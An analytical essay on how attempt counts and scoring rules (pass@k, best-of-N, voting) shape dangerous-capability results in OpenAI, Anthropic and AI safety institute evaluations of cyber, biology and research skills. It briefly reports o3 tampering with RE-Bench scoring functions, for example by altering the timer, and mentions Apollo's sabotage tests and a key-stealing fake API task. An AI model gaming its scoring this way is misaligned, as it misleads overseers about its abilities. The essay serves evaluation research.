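The CTF scores so far can't be compared between developers, because each developer chose its own challenges. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), published in August, introduced a common set that Anthropic later used in its system cards. It has 40 professional-level CTF challenges from four competitions: HackTheBox, SekaiCTF, Glacier and HKCert. Each challenge is listed with the time the first human team took to solve it, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

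In the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues gave eight models one attempt at each challenge, with at most 15 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5%, GPT-4o 12.5%, o1-preview 10% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 7.5%. Each challenge is worth 2.5 percentage points, so Claude led GPT-4o by two challenges. No model solved a challenge that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes.

The researchers then gave the two leading models three attempts and took the best result. With the same scaffold as before, both scored 17.5%, eliminating the lead Claude had with one attempt. GPT-4o's score with three attempts ranged from 10% to 17.5%, depending on the scaffold.

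Zhang and colleagues also divided every challenge into subtasks, each with its own question, to give partial credit. This somewhat resembles the milestone method, but they report the fraction of subtasks solved without converting it into a chance of finishing the challenge. That fraction can differ greatly from the share of challenges solved. On average o1-preview solved 46.8% of the subtasks, the highest of the eight models, but only 10% of the challenges outright.

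### Ten attempts at the same challenges

In November 2024 the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, US AISI and UK AISI, published the results of a joint test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. US AISI gave the model ten attempts at each Cybench challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt. It reported the average success rate, pass@10 and the success rate on each challenge.

The table shows those results beside the original ones. The pass@10 scores for the three older models are calculated from the institute's published success rates.

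| Model | Original paper: one attempt, 15 steps | US institute: pass@1, 100 messages | US institute: pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October | not tested | 26.5% | 32.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June | 17.5% | 25.3% | 35% |
| o1-preview | 10% | 25.8% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 19.0% | 30% |

The October model ranked first on pass@1 and third on pass@10, where the whole difference was one challenge. The June model and o1-preview each solved a different challenge that the October model never solved, and each succeeded in only one of ten attempts. US AISI rightly treated the differences between the October model and the best of the others as smaller than measurement error. GPT-4o gained the most from repetition, trailing the October model by 7.5 points on pass@1 and by 2.5 on pass@10.

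Ten attempts raised the October model's score by only 6 points, because the model solved most challenges either every time or never. It solved eight challenges in all ten attempts, five in some and 27 in none. If each attempt at each challenge had had a 26.5% chance of success, the model's pass@10 would have been 95%.

Repetition had a bigger effect on the difficulty of the hardest challenge solved. In the original paper, the hardest challenge the June model solved had taken the first human team 11 minutes. In the American test, the model solved one that had taken the first human team 75 minutes, but it succeeded in only one of ten attempts. A tester making a single attempt would have missed that success nine times out of ten.

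The first two columns both describe single attempts, yet o1-preview's score is more than twice as high in the second. US AISI had fixed bugs in some challenges, given the models better tools and allowed much longer attempts. It found that limiting attempts to 15 messages significantly lowered every model's success rate, while reducing the limit from 100 to 50 lowered the October model's by less than one percentage point. A wrong flag ended the attempt in the original scaffold, but US AISI's scaffold let the model continue. This change probably helped most with formatting mistakes, since a model is very unlikely to guess a flag by chance.

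US AISI and UK AISI justified pass@10 much as OpenAI had justified pass@128 for its coding interview, on the grounds that a user who can easily check for success can keep trying until the model succeeds. UK AISI applied the measure to 47 CTFs of its own choosing, 32 of them private. The October model solved 90% of the 29 challenges at the level of a technical non-expert and 36% of the 14 at apprentice level. The June model solved 82% and 29%, a difference of one challenge at apprentice level. UK AISI published no average success rates for these CTFs, so readers can't tell whether the October model solved its five apprentice challenges on every attempt or only once each.

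British testers helped the model with a few challenges it had failed, giving hints or editing and regenerating its output when it got stuck. On one apprentice-level challenge that it had failed in all ten attempts, the model could form a correct plan with this help but still couldn't carry it out. Failing with help is better evidence that the model lacked the skill than the ten failures alone.

Neither institute used pass@k for its main autonomy results. The US institute gave each model five attempts at nine machine-learning tasks and averaged the scores. The October model's average was 57% of the way from a simple baseline to the best human result. The institute also plotted best-of-5, and warned that choosing the best run on the same data used to grade it biases the score upwards. The British institute reported average success rates. One of its tasks was to build a fake Anthropic API that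 steals keys, adapted from a METR task and close to the one in the Claude 3 card. The October model succeeded 20% of the time, the June model 50% and GPT-4o 10%. All three reached the 10% pass rate that Anthropic had required in March, though the two versions of the task may differ in difficulty.

In biology, US AISI used LAB-Bench, a public collection of multiple-choice questions. It includes sets of 108 questions on laboratory protocols and 33 on cloning, the same sizes as the sets OpenAI had scored by consensus@32. US AISI reported plain accuracy and didn't say how many times it asked each question. UK AISI didn't publish its biology results.

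## OpenAI from January to October 2025

OpenAI released o3-mini at the end of January 2025. The *Deep Research System Card* (2025), dated 25 February, covers a web research tool built on an early version of o3. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) followed two days later, and the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) on 16 April. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), from July, describes a model that works through a web browser and a command line. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5 and published the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models whose weights anyone can download. It released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming, in September.

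OpenAI moved to a second version of its Preparedness Framework with o3. This version tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and the main question for each is whether a model reaches a threshold called High. OpenAI judged that o3, o4-mini and gpt-oss were below High in all three.

The table gives the attempt counts and scoring rules in the cards for GPT-4.5, o3 and gpt-oss. "Not in the text" means that OpenAI describes the test but gives neither an attempt count nor a scoring rule.

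| Test | GPT-4.5, February | o3 and o4-mini, April | gpt-oss, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTFs | 16 attempts, pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" | same as GPT-4.5 | 16 attempts, pass@12 |
| Cyber range (simulated network) | not reported | 30 or 16 attempts, pass@12; pass@1 with solution code | 30 attempts, pass@12; pass@1 with hints |
| Biology questions, all sets | not in the text | not in the text | not in the text |
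| Coding interview | not in the text | not in the text | not reported |
| SWE-bench Verified | pass@1, count not in the text | pass@1, mean of 4 tries | pass@1, mean of 4 tries for o3 and o4-mini |
| OpenAI pull requests | success per attempt, count not in the text | same as GPT-4.5 | same as GPT-4.5 |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs) | pass@1, one attempt | pass@1, one attempt | not reported |
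| MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) | "pass@1 or pass@n" | not reported | not reported |
| PaperBench (replicating research papers) | not reported | pass@1, 20 papers | pass@1, 10 papers |

### Sixteen attempts, reported as pass@12

In 2024 OpenAI made 12 attempts at each CTF and reported pass@12. For GPT-4.5 it made 16 attempts, "recording the pass@12 metric over the best set of rollouts". OpenAI doesn't explain "best set", which is ambiguous.

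OpenAI may have used the standard pass@k estimator, which averages over every possible group of 12 attempts from the 16. A task with one success would then score 75%, because that success appears in three quarters of the groups. Or OpenAI may have picked the 12 best attempts at each task, in which case a task with one success would score 100%.

| Successes in 16 attempts | Standard estimate of pass@12 | Best 12 attempts |
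|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | 95% | 100% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 100% |
| 4 or more | over 99.9% | 100% |

If OpenAI picked the best 12 of the 16 attempts, its pass@12 is actually pass@16, because the best 12 will include a success if any of the 16 succeeded. That mistake would raise the expected score by at most a third, and by at most 10.5 percentage points. The 10.5-point increase occurs when the model has about a 7% chance of solving each task on any one attempt.

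A third possibility is that OpenAI made 16 attempts with each of several setups and published the results of the best one, since it says that it tried custom scaffolding and prompting "where relevant". The calculation could then be the standard one, with a small upward bias from choosing the highest of several noisy scores.

It is unclear from the cards which of these OpenAI did. It used the same wording for o3, and that wording remains in the web edition of the o3 card, to which OpenAI added a section in April 2026. In the gpt-oss card, OpenAI writes only that it ran 16 attempts and reported pass@12. It may have changed its method or just removed a confusing phrase. The method can't be inferred from the scores either, because OpenAI rounds them to whole percentages and doesn't say how many challenges there are at each level. The standard estimator seems more likely, because a developer that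 wanted to give credit for any success in 16 attempts could have called the result pass@16.

OpenAI gives no reason for moving from 12 attempts to 16. The four extra attempts make the standard estimator only a little less noisy, because each task's estimate is still either zero or at least 75%. For a task that the model solves in 5% of attempts, the true pass@12 is 46%, and the standard deviation of the estimate is 50 percentage points with 12 attempts and 41 with 16.

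GPT-4.5 completed 53% of the high-school challenges, 16% of the collegiate ones and 2% of the professional ones. o4-mini reached 80%, 55% and 41%, and o3 reached 89%, 68% and 59%. These gaps are too large to be explained by the ambiguity about the best set, and the wording was the same for all three models. OpenAI credits the improvement over its earlier reasoning models to better tool use and an ability to make use of long attempts, so the limit on each attempt matters. Unlike the o1 card, the text of these cards doesn't give one.

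The ambiguity could matter more for the comparison with OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI compares pass@12 with a threshold set under its framework, and it concluded that o3 hadn't succeeded "sufficiently" on the professional challenges. If o3's 59% is really pass@16, its expected pass@12 could be as low as about 48%. OpenAI doesn't state the threshold, so nobody outside the company can tell whether that difference would change the conclusion.

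### Zero successes on the cyber range

In April, OpenAI introduced a cyber range, a simulated network on which the model has to carry out a whole attack. In one scenario, the model starts with access to a single machine at an online retailer and has to steal sensitive data from cloud storage. In a smaller scenario with two machines, it has to gain administrator-level access on the second. OpenAI ran each scenario in three setups, giving the model only the goal, a rough plan as a hint, or partial code for the solution. Each setup had 30 attempts in the retailer scenario and 16 in the smaller one. The score was pass@12 for the first two setups and pass@1 for the third.

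No model solved either scenario without the solution code. But at the usual 5% level, thirty failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 9.5% per attempt, which would give a true pass@12 of 70%. Sixteen failures are compatible with a rate of up to 17% and a true pass@12 of up to 89%.

OpenAI also recorded how far each model got, which is better evidence than the zero success counts. Without help, the models didn't get far in the retailer scenario, so a rare full success looks unlikely. In the smaller scenario, o4-mini reached every earlier milestone and failed only at exploiting the final vulnerability properly, so a few dozen more attempts might well have produced a success.

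OpenAI reported that o3 and o4-mini solved both scenarios with high accuracy at pass@1 when given the solution code. If anything, the comparison understates how much the code helped, because the models had 12 attempts without it and only one with it.

By August the range had five scenarios, and OpenAI made 30 attempts at each. It also switched the score for runs with hints from pass@12 to pass@1. This did not change the results, because every model still scored zero without the solution code. A single success in 30 attempts would have scored 3.3% at pass@1 and 40% at pass@12.

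### Biology: new questions and no stated vote

In 2024 OpenAI labelled most of its multiple-choice biology scores consensus@32. The text of the GPT-4.5, o3 and gpt-oss cards doesn't give an attempt count or mention voting for any biology test.

By February 2025 OpenAI had also made the 108 multiple-choice questions of ProtocolQA open-ended, which it considered harder and more realistic. Each question presents a laboratory protocol with a serious error and describes the failed result, and the model has to explain how to fix the protocol. GPT-4.5 scored 18%, o1 24% and deep research 28%. GPT-4o, the weakest model in the o1 system card, had scored 57.4% on the multiple-choice version with voting, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

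Free-text answers are also hard to put to a vote, so the open-ended scores are probably average accuracies, equivalent to pass@1.

OpenAI could easily have used voting on the virology troubleshooting test, which has 350 multiple-choice questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. GPT-4.5 scored 56%, 15 points above GPT-4o, and human experts averaged 40%. For gpt-oss, which can't read images, OpenAI ran text-only versions of the questions. It also reports moving to the final version of the set, which has 322 questions, though its main description of the test still gives 350. That change may affect comparisons between the April and August scores as much as the attempt rule does.

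OpenAI reports two kinds of human baseline, individual experts' scores and the experts' consensus, and the attempt rule determines which is the better comparison for a model's score. On open-ended ProtocolQA, 19 scientists with PhDs had a median score of 42% and a consensus score of 54%. On a multiple-choice test of tacit laboratory knowledge, the 80th-percentile expert scored 63% and the consensus scored 80%. A model's pass@1 is comparable with one expert's score, while its consensus@32 is closer to the experts' consensus. However, the 32 answers all come from one model, so they share its gaps in knowledge.

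How GPT-4.5 compares with the human baselines probably doesn't depend on which rule OpenAI used. Voting over 32 answers had raised Claude 3 Opus's score on graduate-level science questions by about six points. GPT-4.5 scored 72% on the tacit-knowledge test, nine points above the individual baseline and eight below the consensus baseline, so a six-point change in either direction would leave it between the two. It would also stay above the human average on the virology questions, where it led by 16 points.

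In August, OpenAI added TroubleshootingBench after outside reviewers raised concerns about its biology tests. ProtocolQA uses published protocols, so a model might have come across discussion of them in training or online. For the new test, scientists wrote down 52 protocols they had used in their own laboratories and changed several steps of any that came from a publication. They then wrote three questions about each protocol, 156 in total.

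OpenAI uses the 80th-percentile score of 12 experts, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold. All the models scored below it, and o3 came closest. The threshold is also imprecise. With only 12 experts, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score, so replacing one expert could change it. Repeating the questions more often would make the models' scores more precise, but not the threshold.

### Interviews, competitions and research papers

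OpenAI gave both pass@1 and pass@128 in the o1 card for the 18 coding problems from its research engineer interviews. The text of the GPT-4.5 card gives a score of 79% but doesn't specify whether that is pass@1 or pass@128.

GPT-4.5's score was almost certainly pass@1. GPT-4o had already scored 95% at pass@100 the previous August, and GPT-4.5 is unlikely to have done much worse with more attempts. The score also fits pass@1 better. If OpenAI had made exactly 128 attempts at each problem and counted the problems solved at least once, the score would have been a whole number of problems out of 18, such as 14 (78%) or 15 (83%). An average over many attempts can fall between those values.

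Two months later, the release versions of o3 and o4-mini had near-perfect scores, and OpenAI called the test saturated. The gpt-oss model card doesn't include the interview.

OpenAI kept pass@1 for SWE-bench for the same reason as in 2024, but from o3-mini onwards it used its own scaffold instead of Agentless and averaged the results over four tries. The highest score in the o3 system card was 71%, for a version of o3 trained to comply with all requests.

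MLE-bench is harder to interpret. It consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build machine-learning models. An agent usually has 24 hours for each competition, and the score is the share of competitions in which it earns at least a bronze medal. OpenAI defines the measure as "bronze pass@1 or pass@n" but doesn't say which one it plots or what n is. o1, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5 all scored 11%, or about eight competitions.

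If that is pass@1, these models won a medal in about one attempt in nine. If it is, say, pass@8, the rate per attempt could be as low as 1.4%. OpenAI's reasoning about SWE-bench points towards pass@1 here too, because a Kaggle competitor can test a model on the training data but can't see the final scores, and so can't be sure which of eight submissions is the winner.

The other tests of research and engineering are simpler. OpenAI asked models to reproduce code changes (pull requests) that its own staff had made, and counted an attempt as a success if the code passed all the hidden tests. o3 scored 44% and o4-mini 39%. These scores are effectively pass@1, though OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts it averaged. SWE-Lancer credits the model with a freelancer's fee for each job it completes. OpenAI made one attempt per job and warned that results could vary a lot between runs.

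In PaperBench, a model tries to replicate machine-learning papers from scratch, and graders score the result against a long list of requirements. OpenAI labels the scores pass@1, but the test awards partial credit, so they are average marks for a single attempt. In April, o4-mini scored 24%, o1 23% and o3 18%. In August, OpenAI used only the ten of the original 20 papers that needed less than 10 GB of data each. It kept the pass@1 label, but the scores aren't comparable with those from April.

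OpenAI calculates 95% confidence intervals for pass@1 by bootstrapping, which means drawing repeatedly from the attempts already made on each problem and measuring how much the score varies. OpenAI acknowledges that this can make the intervals too narrow, especially with few attempts and success rates near 0% or 100%. For example, if a model fails all four tries at a problem, every redraw also contains four failures, so the problem adds nothing to the interval's width, even though a model that solves the problem 20% of the time would fail all four tries 41% of the time. The intervals also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

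### Open weights and best-of-N

A developer can cut off a customer who sends thousands of suspicious requests to a hosted model, but it can't do this when people run an open-weight model on their own machines, where only the cost of computing limits the number of attempts. This is a good reason to allow more attempts when testing open-weight models. For gpt-oss, OpenAI kept pass@12 from 16 attempts on CTFs but prepared the model for the tests much more extensively.

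*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained versions of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI trained the biology version on tasks related to creating threats, with access to web browsing, and the cyber version on CTFs. The paper reports that the resulting models performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged below High.

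The CTF evidence that the cyber version is less capable than o3 is thin. It scored three percentage points lower on the professional challenges. OpenAI has a little over a hundred challenges across three levels, so that gap is probably one or two challenges, and pass@12 from 16 attempts is too noisy to separate models that close. The professional set is also the only CTF comparison, because OpenAI had trained this version on the collegiate challenges and so left out its collegiate score. It is much safer to conclude that the model is roughly as capable as o3 than that it is less capable.

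Three outside reviewers (METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang) assessed the method before release and made 22 recommendations. One was to use best-of-N scaffolding, which selects one of several outputs, in all the tests. This would probably have raised both pass@1 and pass@12. OpenAI tried such a scaffold on the cyber tests but declined to use it in every test, because it had done some of the experiments elsewhere and expected little further gain.

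OpenAI did act on another suggestion and added plots to the paper showing how the biology and cyber scores rise with the number of trials. These plots are more useful than any single pass@k. If the curve extends far enough, a reader who thinks a realistic attacker would make 5 attempts, or 100, can look up the score for that number instead of accepting OpenAI's choice of 12.

### How the outside testers counted

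Irregular, a security company that was called Pattern Labs until 2025, tested o3 and o4-mini on 36 of its own hacking challenges. OpenAI reports that o3's average success rate was 51% on avoiding detection, 29% on attacking networks and 29% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It also reports that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones.

The first set of figures is pass@1, and the second appears to be a count of challenges solved at least once. If both cover the same 36 challenges, repeated attempts raised o3's result by at least 13 percentage points. It solved 23 challenges, or 64%, but its average success rate can't have been higher than 51%, its best result for any skill. o4-mini also solved 23 challenges, 14 easy and 9 medium.

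Neither OpenAI's summary nor Irregular's account of the o3 tests gives the number of attempts per challenge, so the result on the hard challenges is difficult to interpret. If Irregular made five attempts at each, a model that solves each of the four in 10% of attempts would have a 12% chance of solving none. With 20 attempts at each, the chance would be about 0.02%.

Repeated attempts can also inflate a result when a model cheats, as o3 sometimes did in METR's tests. It tried to cheat the scoring in about 1% of all attempts. On one RE-Bench task, where the goal is to make a piece of code run faster, it successfully tampered with the scoring function in 5 of 24 attempts, for example by altering the timer. METR scored those attempts as zero. If METR had kept the false scores and reported the best of 16 attempts, as Google DeepMind later did on RE-Bench tasks, the reported score would have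 been false about 98% of the time.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, instructed models to sabotage other AI systems and reported the highest score from up to five attempts at each task. o3 averaged 0.58, o4-mini 0.17 and o3-mini 0.05. Some models had fewer than five attempts at some tasks, in a few cases only one, and some of the tests on o3 produced no result. Apollo describes its figures as conservative lower bounds, which is fair for each model separately. Comparisons between models are less reliable, because a model with five attempts has an advantage over a model with one. The gap between o3 and the others is probably too large for unequal attempts to explain all of it, but the published figures don't show which models had fewer attempts.

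Irregular's *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities* describes the tests qualitatively, without attempt counts or success rates. GPT-5 planned and carried out multi-step attacks better than earlier models, and some of its solutions were creative. At other times it identified the right approach but didn't follow it, or spent its effort on simpler ideas that failed. Irregular concluded that GPT-5 was capable of sophisticated attacks "but not reliably", which describes a model whose pass@k is well above its pass@1.

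## Anthropic in 2025

In 2024 Anthropic set its cyber threshold for Claude 3 Opus at one success in five attempts. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, it counted most hacking challenges as solved if the model succeeded once in 30 attempts. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May, Opus 4.1 in August, Sonnet 4.5 in September, Haiku 4.5 in October and Opus 4.5 in November. Opus 4 was the first model to get the stronger ASL-3 safeguards, because Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model needed them.

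The table gives the rules for combining attempts in four of the year's cards. "No rule given" means that Anthropic published scores without stating a rule. Anthropic refers readers to the May card for its Opus 4.1 methods and to the Sonnet 4.5 card for its Haiku 4.5 methods.

| Test | 3.7 Sonnet, February | Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, May | Opus 4.1, August | Haiku 4.5, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTFs built with outside experts | pass@30 | pass@30 | no scores | no scores |
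| Simulated networks, with an attack program | pass@5 | no scores | no scores | no scores |
| Cybench | solved at least once, 34 challenges | pass@30, 39 challenges | solved once in 30, 35 challenges | solved once in 30, 32 challenges |
| Long-form virology | best-of-N, N not given | "max of 5" and "pass@5" | as in May | no rule given |
| DNA synthesis screening evasion | not reported | success on at least one of 10 targets | as in May | no rule given |
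| Multiple-choice biology | best-of-N, N not given | no rule given | no rule given | no rule given |
| SWE-bench Verified, hard problems | mean of 20 attempts | mean of 10 runs | pass@1 | pass@1 |
| AI research tasks | averages and distributions | best run or mean, depending on the task | as in May | not reported |

### Once in thirty attempts

Irregular says in its account of the 3.7 Sonnet tests that the outside experts were its own. In February, Anthropic ran 36 challenges and allowed 30 attempts at each, except for three simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, where the limit was five. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 13 of the 23 easy challenges and 4 of the 13 medium ones, compared with 11 and 2 for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

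Those totals combine tasks given five attempts with tasks given thirty, and failing every attempt is much weaker evidence that the model can't do the task when there were only five. Five failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 45% per attempt, compared with 9.5% for thirty. The model solved two of the three networks with the help of a program that handled the low-level steps of the attack, and its failure on the third is weak evidence that it couldn't solve it.

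Anthropic also used pass@30 to decide whether to run harder tests. It would run them if a model solved medium challenges in the network category, in the "pwn" category (breaking into software on a remote server) and in at least one other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved medium challenges in other categories but failed both network challenges and both pwn challenges, so Anthropic skipped the hard set. This trigger is fairly sensitive, since a model that solved each of those four challenges in only 2% of attempts would have met the network and pwn requirements about half the time.

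In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 again reported pass@30, which counts a challenge as solved if the model solved it at least once in 30 attempts. Its categories add up to 31 solved challenges for Opus 4 and 25 for Sonnet 4. Opus 4 solved 23 of 29 easy challenges, 5 of 15 medium and 3 of 14 hard. Sonnet 4 solved 21 easy, 2 medium and 2 hard.

That makes 58 challenges, but Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* gives the same two counts out of 48, which raises Opus 4's score from 53% to 65% and Sonnet 4's from 43% to 52%. Both sources also give Opus 4 80% on web challenges, so they differ in how many of the other challenges they include. Neither Irregular nor Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), a short notice about Irregular's results, explains the difference or gives an attempt count. Anthropic also says it included Cybench challenges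 in its categories, so Opus 4's 31 isn't a score on Irregular's own challenges alone.

Irregular reports that, on one multi-step web challenge, 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in less than 1% of attempts, Sonnet 4 rarely, and Opus 4 in well over half. If "rarely" means 5%, Sonnet 4 has a 79% chance of solving the challenge at least once in 30 attempts, and Opus 4 is almost certain to. The two models would then usually get the same credit, even though Opus 4 solves the challenge ten times as often.

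Anthropic acknowledged part of this problem in both February and May, when it wrote that solving the network challenges over many attempts may not help novices, who need the model to work on its own, though it could still help experts. It didn't explain in either card why it chose 30 attempts.

### The Cybench series

Anthropic's second set of cyber results came from Cybench, the public collection of 40 CTFs. In February it said these results weren't "load-bearing" for its view of the risk, but they are the closest thing to a continuous series it published in 2025. The October scores for 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4.5 come from Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), a post about improving Claude's security skills.

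| Published | Model | Challenges run | Scoring rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 34 | solved at least once | 14 (41%) |
| February | 3.7 Sonnet | 34 | solved at least once | 15 (44%) |
| May | Opus 4 | 39 | pass@30 | 22 (56%) |
| May | Sonnet 4 | 39 | pass@30 | 22 (56%) |
| August | Opus 4 | 35 | solved once in 30 | 16 (46%) |
| August | Opus 4.1 | 35 | solved once in 30 | 18 (51%) |
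| October, post | 3.7 Sonnet | 37 | pass@10 | 35.9% |
| October, post | Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | pass@10 | 76.5% |
| October, Haiku card | Sonnet 4 | 32 | solved once in 30 | 22 (69%) |
| October, Haiku card | Haiku 4.5 | 32 | solved once in 30 | 15 (47%) |

Anthropic never ran all 40 challenges in these tests, and the number it ran changed every time. It cited infrastructure and time constraints for leaving out one challenge in May, and "implementation difficulties" for leaving out three in the October post. It doesn't list which challenges it ran each time.

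Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 tied in May, but by October Anthropic had published scores of 46% for Opus 4 and 69% for Sonnet 4, without changing the stated rule. Dropping challenges can't explain Opus 4's lower score. The model had solved 22 of 39 challenges in May, so a subset of 35 should include at least 18 that it solved, or 17 if the subset also included the challenge that Anthropic had skipped in May. Anthropic reported 16, so it presumably ran the model again or changed the setup.

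A second run could easily solve one or two fewer challenges. If a model's true success rate on a challenge is 1 in 30, it has a 36% chance of failing all 30 attempts. Opus 4.1's two-challenge lead over Opus 4 is therefore well within the variation expected between runs, and Anthropic described the improvement only as incremental.

Sonnet 4's rise could have happened without a new run only if the model had failed every challenge that Anthropic dropped. That could be the case if Anthropic was removing broken challenges, which no model solves.

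The October post is much better evidence of progress, because it compares the models on the same 37 challenges with the same number of attempts. Anthropic says the pass@10 score doubled in six months. It more than doubled, from 35.9% to 76.5%, though the two models were released closer to seven months apart. Using the 44% from 3.7 Sonnet's own card as the starting point would give an increase of about three quarters, because that February score came from a different subset and allowed an unstated and probably larger number of attempts.

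Neither October percentage corresponds to a whole number of challenges out of 37, and Anthropic defines the score as the expected proportion of problems with at least one success in k trials. Anthropic therefore probably made more than ten attempts at each challenge and used the standard estimator for that proportion.

### One, ten and thirty

Anthropic's post plots Cybench scores for each model with 1, 10 and 30 attempts. This shows how additional attempts affect a model's score, which a single data point could not show.

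A pass@10 score alone doesn't distinguish a model that is unreliable on every challenge from one that is dependable on only some of them. Two imaginary models could both score 65% at pass@10, the first by solving each challenge in a tenth of its attempts, and the second by always solving 65% of the challenges and never solving the rest. With one attempt they would score 10% and 65%, and with thirty they would score 96% and 65%. The second model is more worrying if an attacker has a single chance at a target, but the first is more worrying if the attacker can keep retrying.

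Anthropic's plot, like OpenAI's plots for gpt-oss, allows a comparison that doesn't depend on the developer's choice of k. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to succeed with one attempt than Opus 4.1 was with ten. Since extra attempts can't lower pass@k, Sonnet 4.5 must also lead when both models get one attempt or both get ten. The plot shows that it leads at thirty as well. This is a far stronger result than the gap between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 in August, for which Anthropic gave only the count after 30 attempts.

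By November, Opus 4.5 did even better with a single attempt. *Section 3*, a set of notes on a later Anthropic card, reports a score of 89% at pass@1 on 35 challenges.

In the post, Anthropic also explained why it is worth allowing many attempts, which it had not done in the February and May cards. It wrote that running a test many times is expensive but "better captures the behavior of a motivated attacker or defender" working on a particular problem.

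It supported this with results from CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities in open-source software. Under the public leaderboard's limit of $2 per vulnerability, Sonnet 4.5 scored 28.9%. With no cost limit and 30 trials, it scored 66.7%, at about $45 per task. Anthropic changed the spending limit and the number of trials together, so these scores don't show how much repetition contributed.

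Sonnet 4.5 also found previously unknown vulnerabilities in 5% of the projects with one trial and in over 33% with thirty. If every trial had a 5% chance of success on every project, thirty trials would have found one in 79% of them. The lower result suggests the model's successes cluster in the more vulnerable projects, and that another thirty trials would add less than the first thirty. At $45 a project, the search is still cheap for an attacker, who needs only one good vulnerability and can usually tell when a program has crashed.

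### Best answers and average answers in biology

For 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic said it used best-of-N sampling in all its tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It didn't give N or say how it chose the best output. On a multiple-choice test, best-of-N could mean taking a vote among the N answers, having another model choose one, or giving credit if any of them was correct.

The May card is more specific about two long-form virology tasks, labelling the score on the first "max of 5" and the score on the second "pass@5". Opus 4 scored 0.83 on the first and 0.72 on the second, and Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635. Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out the need for ASL-3 safeguards, a score above 80% as pointing towards that need, and a score in between as calling for further tests. Opus 4's best of five attempts crossed the upper threshold on the first task. Anthropic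 didn't publish the average, so we can't tell whether a typical attempt would have crossed it.

Each virology task has two parts, and the later cards give a score for each part. The total always equals the product of the two scores, allowing for rounding, which fits Anthropic's statement that success requires every subtask. But the scores don't show whether Anthropic used the best complete attempt or the best result on each part.

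Suppose a model gets full marks on each part in half its attempts and half marks in the rest. Its average total is 56%. The best of five complete attempts averages 88%, and combining the best first part with the best second part gives an average of 97%. The model's average would fall between Anthropic's two thresholds, while either kind of maximum would be above the upper one.

In the same card, Anthropic explains why a best score can mislead. It had each model answer SecureBio's "creative biology" questions 30 times, and the scores varied a lot from one answer to the next. Opus 4's mean was 0.45 and Sonnet 4's was 0.37. Taking the best of the 30 answers to each question raised these to 0.81 and 0.74. Anthropic preferred the mean because the answers are hard to verify and an adversary wouldn't know which of them were correct. OpenAI had used essentially the same reasoning for its coding tests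 in 2024.

Anthropic doesn't say why it didn't apply that reasoning to the virology tasks. One possible defence is that most of its tests are meant to rule out a capability, and a generous score makes that conclusion safer. But when the best attempt passes, as Opus 4's did, the result is weak evidence of how much help a user would get. For "rule-in" tests, which are meant to show that a model has crossed a threshold, Anthropic asks for consistent, reliable performance.

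Sonnet 4's virology scores also changed between cards. Its score on the first task rose from 0.55 in May to 0.60 in October, and its score on the second fell from 0.635 to 0.58. The fall may be because the May score was the highest across several versions of the model. A difference of about five points between models on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that one is more capable.

For DNA synthesis screening evasion, a model reaches Anthropic's threshold if it meets every requirement for at least one of ten targets. A model with a 5% chance on each target would have a 40% chance of reaching the threshold in a single pass through all ten. Anthropic reported that no model fully succeeded in any trial, but it didn't say how many trials it ran. It also published scores for each criterion. These show partial progress, but multiplying them wouldn't give the chance of full success, because a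 model may meet different criteria on different targets.

Anthropic gives no attempt count for the May multiple-choice tests and doesn't mention voting. It says it used "10-shot prompting" on the virology questions, and the Haiku 4.5 card has "k-shots=10" beside LAB-Bench, the public set of laboratory questions. Both labels mean that the prompt contained ten worked examples, not that the model had ten attempts, as in pass@10.

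The attempt rule probably matters little to how Anthropic uses these virology questions. Experts averaged 22.1%, and 3.7 Sonnet had already scored higher, so Anthropic considered the test saturated by May. Sonnet 4 later scored 36%, and Haiku 4.5 scored 32%.

### AI research: the best run or the typical one

Anthropic's threshold for software engineering requires a model to complete most tasks of two to eight hours "reliably", so Anthropic averaged the pass rate over repeated runs. It used the 42 hardest valid problems in SWE-bench Verified and set the threshold at 50%, or 21 problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 9.65 problems on average over 20 attempts, Sonnet 4 solved 15.4, Opus 4 solved 16.6 and Opus 4.1 solved 18.4. By October the set had grown to 45 problems, of which Haiku 4.5 solved 16.45.

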